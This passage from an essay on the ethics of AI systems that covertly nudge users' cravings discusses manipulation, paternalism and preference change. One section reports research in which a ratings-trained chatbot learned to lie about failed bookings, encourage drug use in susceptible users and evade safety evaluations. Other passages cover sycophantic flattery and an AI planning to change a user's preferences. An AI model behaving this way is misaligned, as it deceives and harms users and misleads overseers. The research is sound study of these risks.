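To measure harm, researchers have to decide what to compare the result with. If they compare it with the user's starting point, any large change counts as harm, including the loss of a craving the user wanted to lose. Carroll and colleagues discuss comparing it instead with an estimate of how the person would have changed without the system. The shame prompt leaves the user's craving half a point higher than no message would, and two and a half points higher than the recall prompt would. If the craving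 would have faded to 6 by itself, an app whose user ends up at 6 has achieved nothing.

A good purpose makes no direct difference to the first three dimensions. It improves the fourth only if the system's learned behaviour matches it.

### What models learned from users' ratings

Experiments have shown that this kind of failure can happen. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, AI-simulated users talked with the model and rated its answers, and training made the kinds of answers they liked more likely. The model had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well at the start.

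In one setting, users asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to pretend that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. In another, users described temptations such as drug use and liked being encouraged, so the model learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme.

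Williams and colleagues then made the second setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and give them harmful answers, while treating everyone else properly. This matches the example with 10% of users, except that the model exploited a desire for approval instead of shame. An audit of randomly chosen conversations would mostly have found good advice.

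The remedies the researchers tried did not work reliably. Mixing safety training into each round did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using other AI models to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. When the researchers let the model reason privately in writing, it sometimes seemed to be planning to manipulate users. More often it justified whatever training had rewarded, which makes written reasoning poor evidence of intent.

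The users were simulated, and the researchers planted clues that some were gullible or overdependent, which probably made them easier to identify than real people would be. The model was also small, even by 2024 standards. The experiments show that training on ratings can lead a model to target susceptible people, but not how often this happens in products. Williams and colleagues expected stronger training methods to make such manipulation more effective, because the problem comes from the feedback.

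A milder version reached the public on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. The company later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

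Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The flattery was obvious and went to everyone, which helps explain why users noticed it within days. A system that shamed one user in ten and helped the rest would be much harder to detect, especially since the shamed users would be the least likely to complain. After these cases, a developer who trains an app on users' ratings of their own craving without checking whether some users are hiding it can hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

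## Whether manipulation for a person's own good is wrong

Even if the craving-reducing system manipulates its users, its designers may be doing nothing wrong, or the benefit may justify the wrong they do. That depends on how wrong manipulation is before its benefits are considered. It also depends on what makes manipulation wrong, because helping the user might remove what people object to.

### How wrong manipulation is

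The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three views on whether manipulation is wrong, using a case like this one. A bomber under arrest has hidden a bomb in a city and plans to stay silent until it goes off. An interrogator plays on the bomber's vanity until he boasts about where the bomb is.

| View of manipulation | Is it wrong to manipulate the bomber? | Would an honest method that worked as well be morally better? |
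|---|---|---|
| **Absolutely wrong** | Yes, whatever the consequences | Yes |
| **Pro tanto wrong** | In one respect, but saving lives outweighs it | Yes |
| **Prima facie wrong** | No, the circumstances cancel the presumption against it | No |

Few philosophers hold the absolute view, which resembles Kant's claim that lying is always wrong. The other two views allow the interrogator to go ahead. They differ over whether anything still counts against what he does, and so over whether he should prefer an honest method if he has one.

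Marcia Baron has defended a combination of the two. Some manipulation isn't wrong at all, such as a feint in football or a play that works on the audience's emotions. When nothing cancels the presumption that manipulation is wrong, it is pro tanto wrong, and other considerations may or may not outweigh that wrong. Footballers agree to play knowing that their opponents will try to fool them, but the user who gets the disgust prompt at 10:40 has made no such agreement, so on this view the designers need a justification.

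Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, denies that manipulation is even pro tanto wrong. He argues that no feature that could make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He counts much ordinary tact as manipulation, including the small tricks people use to put an insecure guest at ease. Even if he is right about manipulation in general, the designers would still have to justify the disgust prompt's exaggeration and the system's hidden timing.

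### When the user is better off

Harm is the simplest explanation of why manipulation is wrong. Manipulators often use people for their own gain, and manipulation within a relationship can lead to abuse. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people, if any, defend the view that harm is the only reason manipulation is wrong. On that view, an AI that manipulated a user into sleeping better would have done nothing wrong if the user wasn't harmed. Health officials can't settle whether a nudge was wrongfully manipulative just by showing that it made people healthier.

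Harm can still matter when manipulation is meant to help, because benefactors make mistakes. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives a Kantian and a welfarist reason for thinking manipulation wrong. The Kantian reason is that it insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfarist reason is that it replaces the choices of people who know their own lives with the choices of outsiders who probably know less. For example, a user who trades funny videos at midnight with her sister abroad looks, in the system's records, like someone on a binge. Suppose the system helps nine users in ten, but the tenth loses her nightly contact with her sister. Only the tenth is worse off, although the designers treated all ten alike. Anyone who thinks the other nine also have a complaint needs a reason other than harm.

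Manipulation can do harm beyond its effect on the person manipulated. John Stuart Mill thought that lying makes liars less honest and weakens trust in general, as Stokke explains. A company that manipulates users into going to bed might similarly become more willing to manipulate them into renewing their subscriptions.

Noggle argues instead that if manipulation works by introducing mistakes, it is bad because mistakes are bad. On this view, making a user find harmless videos revolting is still objectionable, because the user's revulsion is a mistake even if it is useful. But this seems to understate the wrong. People who discover that someone has manipulated them often feel violated, which is more than they would feel on learning that they had misjudged a video.

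### Losing autonomy, or gaining it

Autonomy means governing one's own life, and manipulation seems to interfere with it. But some manipulation increases autonomy overall. In one of the Stanford entry's examples, a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that later gives her a choice of careers and makes her better at examining her own decisions. Similarly, a user who stops reaching for the phone without thinking has more evenings to spend as they choose.

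Defenders of the autonomy explanation could say that such manipulation isn't wrong, but Tonya's case counts against this. Irving's tactic supported her own decision to leave an abusive partner, yet honest help would still have been better. They could more plausibly say that the tactic reduced her autonomy for an evening but increased it for years, so it was pro tanto wrong but justified overall. This answer suits a single intervention better than six months of nightly prompts. It also won't satisfy people who think it wrong to reduce someone's autonomy now even to increase it later.

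Thomas Hill treats autonomy as a right to make one's own decisions, free from manipulation among other things, about matters that deeply affect one's life. Stokke discusses Hill's example of a woman who hides information from her roommate to stop her from calling an ex-boyfriend who is bad for her. Hill thinks only preventing "a major disaster" or protecting a more stringent right could justify this. Whether to watch one more video tonight hardly counts as such a matter, but what someone will want a year from now may well count. Hill's right might therefore allow an occasional disgust prompt but rule out a programme of them.

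Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that autonomy has relatively little to do with why people shouldn't manipulate each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she gives two reasons. The first is that manipulation usually relies on people making their own choices. Someone who sees the maggots, for example, still decides whether to open the app. The second is that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation, since it is often harmless and sometimes valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which tends to involve a good deal of manipulation.

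One reply to her first reason is that people can make their own choices and still lose control of the results. If a friend lies to you about when your train leaves, you still decide when to set off, but you miss the train. This reply works best when manipulation frustrates someone's aims. It works less well for a user who wants to be asleep by midnight and manages it because of the disgust prompt, since they get the result they wanted.

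Her second reason is less convincing for apps than for love affairs. People who are dating know that the other person is trying to impress them and can do the same in return, but users of a covert system don't know what it is doing and can't influence it in the same way.

### Treating people as devices

If Buss is right, the objection to helpful manipulation needs another basis. Claudia Mills wrote that manipulators treat reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one. Hill traces a similar idea to Kant, interpreting his duty of respect to include reasoning with people instead of influencing them with non-rational techniques.

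The objection that manipulation treats people as things still applies when the manipulation helps them. A mechanic who services a car carefully does the car good but still treats it as a machine. Similarly, designers who test forty pictures of maggots to see which sends the most people to bed may sincerely want them to sleep well, but they are adjusting their users instead of reasoning with them.

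The Kantian objection to manipulation could rule out too much. Kant's idea of a rational agent is very intellectual, and if respect allowed only argument, comforting anybody would be disrespectful. In 2003 Patricia Greenspan described some gentler cases of manipulation. A lecturer feigns uncritical enthusiasm for a subject so that its problems won't discourage beginners. Someone cheers up a depressed friend by drawing attention to what is going well. The students and the friend would share the goal if they understood the whole situation, but explaining it beforehand would spoil the effect.

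Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship. Friends generally accept that they will try to cheer each other up. What an app's users accept depends on why they installed it. Users of a sleep app would expect encouragement to put the phone down, but users of a video app would not have accepted the same message timed for a moment of weakness.

### Whose end the benefactor pursues

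In *Manipulation and Practical Agency*, Massimo Renzo defends the Kantian complaint without supposing that manipulators bypass anyone's reasoning. He treats manipulation as a distinctive kind of interference with how autonomous people exercise their agency. Manipulators need their targets to go on responding to reasons, because they have built those responses into a plan. For example, the designers of the disgust prompt chose the picture to lead the user to a particular conclusion, and the prompt works only if the user draws it. Renzo says manipulators thereby turn a person's agency "against itself" and use it for their own ends.

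This seems to leave out benefactors, who pursue the other person's ends. Renzo replies, in a passage that the Stanford entry quotes, that a benefactor still imposes the end of ensuring that you achieve your goal. Such benefactors care about your happiness but don't treat you as "free to choose whether to pursue your own ends and how".

The reply is easy to accept when the user enjoys the videos and sees no problem with them, because the designers have then chosen the goal as well. It is harder to accept when the user has deleted the app twice and longs to stop wanting it. In the encyclopedia article *Paternalism*, Grill (2012) distinguishes substituting your judgement for someone else's from substituting your agency for theirs. Substituting agency is possible when a person has already decided what to do but fails to do it, perhaps through weakness of will. For the second user, the designers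 seem to supply only the missing agency.

Part of Renzo's complaint still holds. Wanting to be free of a craving doesn't settle how quickly to get rid of it, by what means or with what exceptions. If this user decides one Friday to stay up watching old clips with a friend, and doesn't count it as a lapse, a system designed to ensure success will send the maggots anyway. It would also keep sending prompts if the user decided that the effort wasn't worth it.

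The complaint would not apply if the user had asked for exactly this treatment. Odysseus told his sailors to tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens and to ignore him if he begged to be released. When they refused to untie him, they imposed only what he had chosen. A system would likewise be open, though unpleasant, if the user had asked it for the nastiest pictures available, at unpredictable times, with no exceptions on Fridays.

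A user who longs to stop but has never asked falls somewhere in between. The designers may be confident that this person would agree, but Grill points out that hypothetical consent isn't strictly consent, and the designers could ask on a single screen. Renzo's reply therefore identifies a wrong here, though a minor one if they have guessed correctly. The reply can't rest on the imposed end alone, because a friend who openly argues that you should leave your phone in the kitchen also wants you to succeed, and nobody would object to that. The objection is to pursuing the end by a method that keeps you from deciding whether to go along.

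### A vice, or the infringement of some other right

Baron also treats manipulativeness as a vice of character. It is a vice of excess in Aristotle's sense, and it concerns how much people try to influence others, by what means, when and for what ends. The opposite vice is doing too little, such as letting a guest drive home drunk. A good aim therefore carries some weight, since having bad ends is one way to be manipulative. Her view also implies that designers who ignored users begging for help would have a fault of their own.

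But people can choose a good end and still go too far in pursuing it. Sending maggots to tired strangers every night probably does go too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people can also try too hard to influence you without manipulating you, for example by continuing to offer sound arguments after you have asked them to stop. An entirely honest app could pester its users in the same way.

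Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is ever wrong simply because it is manipulation. On her Reductive View, wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right against interference. In *Manipulation in Work and Play*, Parmer (2024) reviews the cases Gibert relies on. A saleswoman shows a customer the expensive suits first, so that he will pay more for a sweater. A basketball player taunts a cautious opponent into taking bad risks. A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity, and owes him no apology afterwards. All three manipulators make someone's reasoning worse, but Gibert thinks none of them does anything even pro tanto wrong.

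Parmer isn't persuaded. The police don't owe the hostage taker an apology for locking him up either, yet locking people up is ordinarily wrong and needs a special justification. Parmer also doubts that tactics like these in law, negotiation and games are innocent. If they are, the conventions of competition might explain why, without showing that manipulation is harmless elsewhere.

A case about dating creates more trouble for Gibert's view. Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says this is wrong because it infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc, because Gibert offers no general theory of such rights and would need one that forbids misleading people but permits manipulating them. Renzo has also criticised Gibert's view. His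 own account explains the disagreement, because if manipulation interferes with agency in a way nothing else does, it can be wrong without infringing any further right.

On Gibert's view, designers who got permission to use people's data and sent nothing misleading might infringe no right, even if they timed every message for a weak moment. An engagement company that took the same care could make the same claim. Few of its users would be satisfied with that, but her approach suggests asking exactly what they could complain about.

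### What users could complain about

For example, a user might wish they watched fewer videos. Their habit would get worse on the engagement system and fade over six months on the craving-reducing system. The table lists what this user could say to the company if they found out how its system had influenced them.

| Complaint | Which company has to answer it |
|---|---|
| "You waited until I was tired." | **Both** |
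| "You hid how you chose the moment and the words." | **Both** |
| "You studied my habits without asking me." | **Both** |
| "You would have sent me anything that worked." | **Both** |
| "You left me worse off." | Engagement company |
| "You made money from my bad nights." | Engagement company |
| "You worked against what I was trying to do." | Engagement company |
| "You let me misunderstand what you were after." | Craving-reducing company |
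| "You set out to change what I want." | Craving-reducing company |

The good aim removes three serious complaints, and most people would rather have been a customer of the company that reduces cravings. But it leaves the four complaints that apply to both companies. The last complaint also applies to some extent to the engagement company, since a feed may change what people want, but for that company the change is a by-product of getting them to return.

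Some of these answers depend on the details. If a company that reduces cravings charges by the month, it might also be at fault for profiting from bad nights. If the user had liked the videos and wanted to go on liking them, the company would have acted against their wishes too, and perhaps left them worse off.

How much the shared complaints matter depends on what makes manipulation wrong. If it is wrong because it treats people as devices, the most serious complaint is that the company would have sent anything that worked. Someone who accepts Gibert's view would give more weight to the use of personal data without permission. If manipulation is wrong only because it causes harm, none of the four complaints matters in itself, which is another reason to doubt that harm is all that makes it wrong.

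### Whether the open system would work as well

If the interrogator could learn where the bomb was by asking, saving the city wouldn't justify manipulating the bomber. More generally, good results can justify a pro tanto wrong only if there is no less wrongful way to get them. So the covert system's benefits count in its favour only where they exceed what the open one would achieve.

Suppose a user stays up too late five nights a week. The covert system would reduce this to two nights, and the open system to two and a half. The covert system would therefore prevent three late nights a week, only half a night more than the open system. That extra half night has to justify the secrecy and the unrequested pressure. If the open system also got the user down to two nights, the secrecy and pressure would bring no added benefit.

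Nobody has measured this difference for cravings, but the experiments on disclosed nudges that Michaelsen reviewed suggest it may be small. An open system can also send messages when the user can least resist them, provided the user has agreed to it. That is the best moment to send a message, and some designers might expect a large difference because they think only a hidden system can use it.

An open system can't help people who turn it down. Suppose 60 users in 100 accept its offer. A covert system would also reach the other 40, so its defenders can claim that only manipulation could help them. Some of the 40 will have missed or misunderstood the offer, and the company can ask them again more clearly. The rest refused. Manipulation may be the only way to change their habits, but they also have the strongest complaint against it, because the company would be overruling a decision they had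 made.

Even when manipulation is the only way to help someone, the good at stake must be large enough to justify it. Stokke considers a husband who fears that his wife will attempt suicide and tells her there are no sleeping pills in the house when there are. Many people would excuse him because her life may depend on the lie. Far fewer would excuse the roommate who hid information to prevent a bad reunion, and most late nights do even less harm.

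Covert prompts might be justified for an exceptional user, such as someone who has lost a job through lack of sleep and for whom every open method has failed. That person is closer to Gorin's severely depressed patient, whose doctor frames the information to get her to the right decision. But this wouldn't justify using covert prompts on everyone else who had downloaded the same app, and the company would have to offer each user the open system first to find out who the exceptions were.

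## Libertarian paternalism when the preferences themselves change

An open system asks people before it tries to change them. Thaler and Sunstein defend a more permissive approach, libertarian paternalism, in which planners can steer people without asking, provided that people can easily refuse and will judge themselves better off. The craving-reducing system looks like a good candidate for this defence, except that over six months it changes what its users want, and therefore how they will judge it.

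### Steering that leaves people free

The main example in *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) is saving for retirement. At most American employers, workers had to fill in a form to join a savings plan. When one company enrolled everyone who didn't opt out, initial participation rose from 49% to 86%.

Sunstein and Thaler think steering people's choices helps because people often choose badly for themselves. In a study they describe, employees compared the likely retirement incomes from three portfolios, without knowing that one was their own. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to their colleagues' median choice.

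The approach has two main conditions, besides a willingness to defend the policy in public. First, people must be able to refuse with almost no effort or expense. Sunstein called this "one-click paternalism" in a guest blog post, *Libertarian Paternalism and the “Yeah, Whatever” Heuristic*. Second, the nudge must make people better off "as judged by themselves", a phrase from the 2008 book *Nudge*. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains this condition as an imaginary interview. After the nudge, someone asks the person whether they are glad of it, and the person has unlimited time, all the relevant evidence and no biases. Planners have to work out how the person would answer.

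In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) says the condition is meant to limit what paternalists may do, not to answer the charge of paternalism, which he and Thaler accept. Neither condition rules out manipulation, though. The disgust prompt could meet both, since it is easy to ignore and a well-rested user might be glad of it the next morning.

### Some order has to come first

A cafeteria manager has to put the food in some order, and the order affects what people eat. Thaler and Sunstein give the manager three options: arrange the food to make customers better off, arrange it at random, or arrange it to make them as obese as possible. The first is paternalistic, but they doubt anyone would prefer the other two. On this argument, people who reject all paternalism reject something planners often can't avoid.

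A feed also has to have some order, so the argument gives a reason to put the breathing exercise above the quarrel. It gives much less support to the 10:40 message, because the app could send nothing. Even in the feed, it doesn't justify every way of choosing the order, just as the crowding in the subway car in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example didn't excuse Jones for shoving his rival out of the door.

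A defender could answer that Jones meant harm, whereas the cafeteria manager means well. But if Jones shoved the man out because he had noticed that the man was on the wrong train, many people would forgive him because he was helping, not because the carriage was crowded, and they might still ask why he didn't just tell the man.

Thaler and Sunstein would also let the manager move the desserts to a separate counter, which helps diners who can resist a cake they have to get up for. The manager doesn't have to do this, so the case for it depends on whether diners would judge themselves better off, rather than on the inevitability of choosing some arrangement.

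### Means and ends

Means paternalists help people reach goals they already have, while ends paternalists steer people towards goals the planners consider better. Sunstein's model for means paternalism is a GPS device, which can find a better route than you can but lets you choose the destination.

One of his examples is Ted, who smokes, wishes he had never started and can't quit. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets upset him so much that he stops, and he is glad. A reluctant scroller, who has deleted the video app twice and wants the craving gone, is in much the same position. Reducing that craving is means paternalism, at least if the designers reduce it only as far as the user wanted. A contented scroller likes the videos and doesn't want to like them less, so reducing their craving is ends paternalism, even if it would improve their sleep.

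Sunstein thinks there are many people like Ted. He surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% said they had an issue of self-control. He calls this a preliminary test. The question mentioned food, smoking, drink and saving, but not phones.

Many users will have no settled view about their scrolling. Pettigrew would allow planners to steer such people towards a goal they would have set for themselves if they had thought about it. He objects to governments, and perhaps other powerful bodies, steering people towards goals they would not have set, because this lets the powerful shape what everyone else wants.

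### Both systems produce satisfied users

The invented numbers below show how much each user values a life of nightly scrolling and a life of quiet evenings, out of 10.

| | Nightly scrolling | Quiet evenings |
|---|---|---|
| **Contented scroller, before** | 6 | 5 |
| **Reluctant scroller, before** | 4 | 7 |
| **Either user after six months of the engagement system** | 8 | 2 |
| **Either user after six months of the craving-reducing system** | 3 | 9 |

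If left alone, both users would keep their present values and scroll on about half their evenings. If a mixed life is worth the average of the two unmixed lives, it is worth 5.5 to each user.

After six months of the engagement system, even users who were reluctant to scroll at first do so every night. They value that life at 8 and the mixed life at only 5, so they are glad of the system by 3 points. Users of the craving-reducing system spend quiet evenings, which they value at 9, and they value the mixed life at 6, so they are also glad by 3 points. Asking people afterwards whether they are glad, or how glad, therefore can't tell us which system to prefer.

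An engagement system that left people with regrets, as real feeds often do, would fail the test. But a system trained on satisfaction is rewarded for removing the regret. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice keeps eating badly and ends up truly satisfied.

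Sunstein accepts that his test can't always choose between two nudges. In his example, Mary is equally happy with a cheap or an expensive health insurance plan, as long as it is the default. The test still excludes nudges that people end up disliking. To choose among the rest, he says, planners may have to look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they choose actively. He also admits that it may not be entirely comforting if a nudge passes because it changed people's preferences, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith loves Big Brother. According to *Agentic preferences* (Fabian and Dold, 2022), several critics consider it a serious obstacle to nudging that preferences can depend on the nudge in this way.

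Judging the systems by welfare might well favour the one that reduces cravings, since lost sleep is bad for people whatever they think of it. But planners would then need a view of what is good for people that doesn't come from those people, and the test was supposed to keep such views in check.

Thaler and Sunstein suggested that planners who can't measure welfare could pick the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of. Very few employees leave a retirement plan after automatic enrolment, which suggests it suits them. This method doesn't help here, because few people would leave either kind of AI once they had come to love what it gave them.

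### Weighing the earlier self against the later one

Some experiences change people so much that their earlier judgement is a poor guide too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how people learn what something is like, which they couldn't have learned any other way, and how their core preferences or goals change. Falling in love for the first time can do both. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the test gives no single answer for such decisions, because people might be happy with their choice either way. They think facts about welfare might settle the matter, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

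Losing craving in general, as Buddhists hope to, might be transformative, though losing interest in one video app hardly is. Someone who has carried a phone since childhood may have no idea what it is like to spend an evening without the urge to check it.

Asking people what they prefer both before and after a nudge isn't enough to justify it, as Pettigrew shows with the example of someone deciding whether to adopt a child. At present this person values life as a parent at 128 and a child-free life at 120. As a parent, they would value everything far less, rating parenthood at 12 and a child-free life at 8. They would prefer parenthood at both times, yet it seems wrong to nudge them into it. An AI that reduces cravings could cause a similar problem if it weakened desires indiscriminately. Its users might prefer quiet evenings both before and after using it, but by the end they would care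 little for those evenings or anything else.

Pettigrew's solution treats a person as a series of selves, with the present self deciding for them all. Each self in a possible life would assign that life a value, and the life's overall value is a weighted average of these. People may give their present self extra weight, but they must normally give every other self some weight too, unless they find its values morally abhorrent. A nudge is legitimate if it scores higher than the alternatives on the person's weighted values both before and after their preferences change.

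Suppose that before the change both scrollers give their earlier self three quarters of the weight and their later self one quarter. The craving-reducing system is then worth ¾ × 5 + ¼ × 9 = 6 for the contented scroller.

| | Left alone | Engagement system | Craving-reducing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contented scroller** | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| **Reluctant scroller** | 5.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The craving-reducing system is better than leaving the user alone for both users, while the engagement system is better only for the contented scroller. If each user's later self then gives its own preferences three quarters of the weight, both systems pass this test for both users when judged afterwards, so the result depends on the judgement made beforehand.

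This result modestly favours the craving-reducing system, and it depends on the weights. If the contented scroller gave more than seven eighths of the weight to present values, the craving-reducing system would fail for them. If the reluctant scroller split the weight equally, the engagement system would score 6 and pass, even though it turns them into what they were trying not to become. Pettigrew lets people give less weight to a future self whose values seem alien to them, which would often prevent this. But a company would have to find out what weights its users give, and many people have never set any. For those people, it would need strong evidence of how they would set them, which Pettigrew concedes is hard to get.

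### When an AI can change the person who rates it

Carroll and colleagues express this problem in the mathematics that engineers use to train AI. In the usual model, an AI in state s takes action a, moves to state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The function R represents what the person wants and never changes. They add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes Rθ(s, a, s′), and an action can change θ as well as s. The AI can now increase its reward either by giving people what they want or by changing what they want.

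In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and the first one is worth −100 to him. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each one after that is worth +100. If the AI adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, the total is −100 after one showing, 0 after two and +100 after three. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. The researchers prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after changing to the second. If the changed person would give a higher average reward than the unchanged person ever could, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

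They then compare eight objectives that developers could give an AI.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Real-time reward** | The person at each moment | The AI gains by making them easier to please |
| **Final reward** | The person at the end | The AI can ignore every earlier objection |
| **Initial reward** | The person at the start | The AI may block later changes of mind |
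| **Natural shifts reward** | The person they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them do better than that |
| **Constrained real-time reward** | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| **Myopic reward** | The person now, with no planning ahead | The AI is less capable and may still show clickbait |
| **Privileged reward** | The version of the person that designers consider correct | Designers have to decide whose values are right |
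| **ParetoUD** | Every version the person could become | Often only inaction satisfies them all |

Judging the AI by what the user's earlier self wanted seems to give it no reason to make the user easier to please, but it could also hold the user to a wish they no longer have. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet. His AI assistant motivates him to become one, he hates it, and the assistant keeps him at it because that is what his earlier self wanted. A user who once dreamed of giving up screens for ever could get stuck in the same way.

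ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, allows only influence that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as having no AI. Even a version who may never exist can therefore veto an influence. If the AI could have turned the reluctant scroller into a devoted one, it must also satisfy the devoted scroller, who rates quiet evenings at 2 and the old mixed life at 5. So the AI does nothing to bring about quiet evenings, although the actual user wants them.

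Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off between an AI that seldom does anything and difficult moral judgements about which influence is acceptable. Designers can't always settle those judgements mathematically, because the same numbers can also describe influence that seems desirable. For example, a child might hate the first piano lesson as much as Bob hated his first conspiracy theory, and love the later lessons as much as he loved the later theories.

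### Preferences about one's own preferences

Piano lessons and conspiracy theories may differ in what people think of the change. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) use the term "guilty pleasure" for cases such as enjoying a film and wishing you didn't. They also discuss preferences about what to want in future, such as one author's wish to like mushrooms. In their view, a recommender does something bad if it changes people's preferences against such wishes or stops people from fulfilling them. The engagement system does this to the reluctant scroller, and the craving-reducing system does it to a contented scroller who wants to go on enjoying the videos.

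These meta-preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences, so they are a firmer guide than what someone wants at a given moment. But Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. For example, if someone loves watching videos and vaguely feels they ought to prefer novels, that feeling alone doesn't justify changing their tastes.

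People also care about how their preferences change. Pettigrew notes that someone can be glad of a choice without being glad that a nudge led them to it, perhaps because they want to direct their own life, even if they make mistakes. Planners therefore need to consider how people value the nudge as well as the result. For example, the reluctant scroller might value quiet evenings at 7 if they get there knowingly, but at 5 if hidden prompts lead them there. If their later self doesn't mind either way, and the earlier self again has three quarters of the weight, the open system scores 7.5 and the covert one scores 6, which is still higher than the score for leaving the user alone.

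Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender able to predict how an item would change someone's preferences could ask permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. They also note that the system could get around this by first changing people's meta-preferences and then getting their consent to everything else. Recording a user's wishes before the system starts would make this harder, but it could also hold back someone who later changes their mind for good reasons. Some people will have no such wishes to record. Grill points out that preferences about how choices are presented may be just as indeterminate as preferences about the options.

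Asking in advance can still work well. Thaler and Sunstein describe Save More Tomorrow, a programme that invites employees to commit part of their future pay rises to their pension. In the first company to use it, participants raised their saving from 3.5% to 11.6% of pay in a little over two years, and very few dropped out. The people who joined had presumably wanted to save more already, so they resemble the reluctant scroller more than the contented one.

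### Opting out of a system that keeps adjusting

An easy opt-out could protect people even if nobody can agree on whose judgement counts. It works well for a pension because the employee refuses once and the employer stops. But *Hypernudge* (Yeung, 2016) describes a kind of nudge that tries again after a refusal.

A speed hump is a static nudge because it stays the same even when drivers ignore the jolt and take it fast. When a driver ignores a direction from Google Maps, the program uses the car's new position and live traffic data to suggest a new one. Yeung calls nudges that use data in this way hypernudges. They adjust to what each person does and to trends across the population, and they send data back to their designers for other uses.

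Sunstein and Yeung thus use much the same device to make very different points. Drivers choose their own destination, so a new route after a wrong turn helps them. The contented scroller, however, never chose to lose the craving. When the scroller swipes away the meditation message, the craving-reducing system treats the refusal as a wrong turn and tries different wording at a different time the next day.

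Each refusal may take only one tap, but the chance of giving in at least once grows with every prompt. If every prompt has a one in ten chance of working, someone who gets one a night has about a 4% chance of resisting them all for thirty nights (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). That chance is smaller if the prompts become more effective.

A switch that turned off the whole system would protect users better than the freedom to ignore each message. But users would have to know about it, and Yeung doubts that notices are enough. She cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies people accept online would take 244 hours a year. Users would also have to want to use the switch, and a system that changes preferences may remove that wish before they think of leaving. Reversing the default, so that the system stopped every month until the user restarted it, would help with both problems. Users who forgot to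 restart it would be free of it, though those whose tastes had already changed might well switch it back on.

### Teaching people to manage without prompts

A boost teaches people to overcome a weakness themselves, whereas many nudges work around the weakness and leave it in place. For a phone craving, a boost might be a short course in noticing an urge and waiting for it to pass. Because learning takes effort, anyone who doesn't want to change can refuse by doing nothing. Those who learn the skill can use it to resist any app, including the one that offered the course.

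Hertwig and Ryall (2019), in *Nudge Versus Boost*, examine whether a planner would offer a boost if it were free, instant and permanent. In their model, a planner and an individual face a series of decisions and want the same outcome on only some of them. The planner can either nudge the individual or boost them by removing the bias that makes nudging possible. A nudge leaves both options open for later decisions, but a boost permanently ends the planner's ability to nudge, so the planner may withhold it even when boosting would be better for both of them today.

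An example with invented numbers shows why. When the planner and the person agree, a boost is worth 10 to the planner and a nudge is worth 8. When they disagree, a nudge is worth 10 and a boost is worth nothing, because a boosted person goes their own way. If they disagree on one decision in five, then five decisions bring the planner 4 × 10 = 40 with the boost and 4 × 8 + 10 = 42 with nudges. A planner patient enough to care about the later decisions will keep the nudge. With these numbers, the nudge is better for the planner whenever the two disagree on more than one decision in six.

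A company might withhold the course because it wants users to renew their subscriptions, but it could also do so without a profit motive, because it wants them to give up more craving than they want to lose. Designers with Buddhist convictions could agree with the reluctant scroller that the late nights should go, and also hope to wean the same person off weekend films later. If they taught the skill now, the user would give up the late nights and keep the films.

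Real boosts take time and money, which Hertwig and Ryall say makes planners even less likely to offer them. Those demands are also a legitimate reason to nudge, since someone exhausted at 10:40 may not manage a course. A company that nudged for this reason could offer the lessons at lunchtime and send fewer prompts as the user learned, as the mindfulness teachers did when they gradually withdrew their spoken guidance.

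## When people approve of nudges

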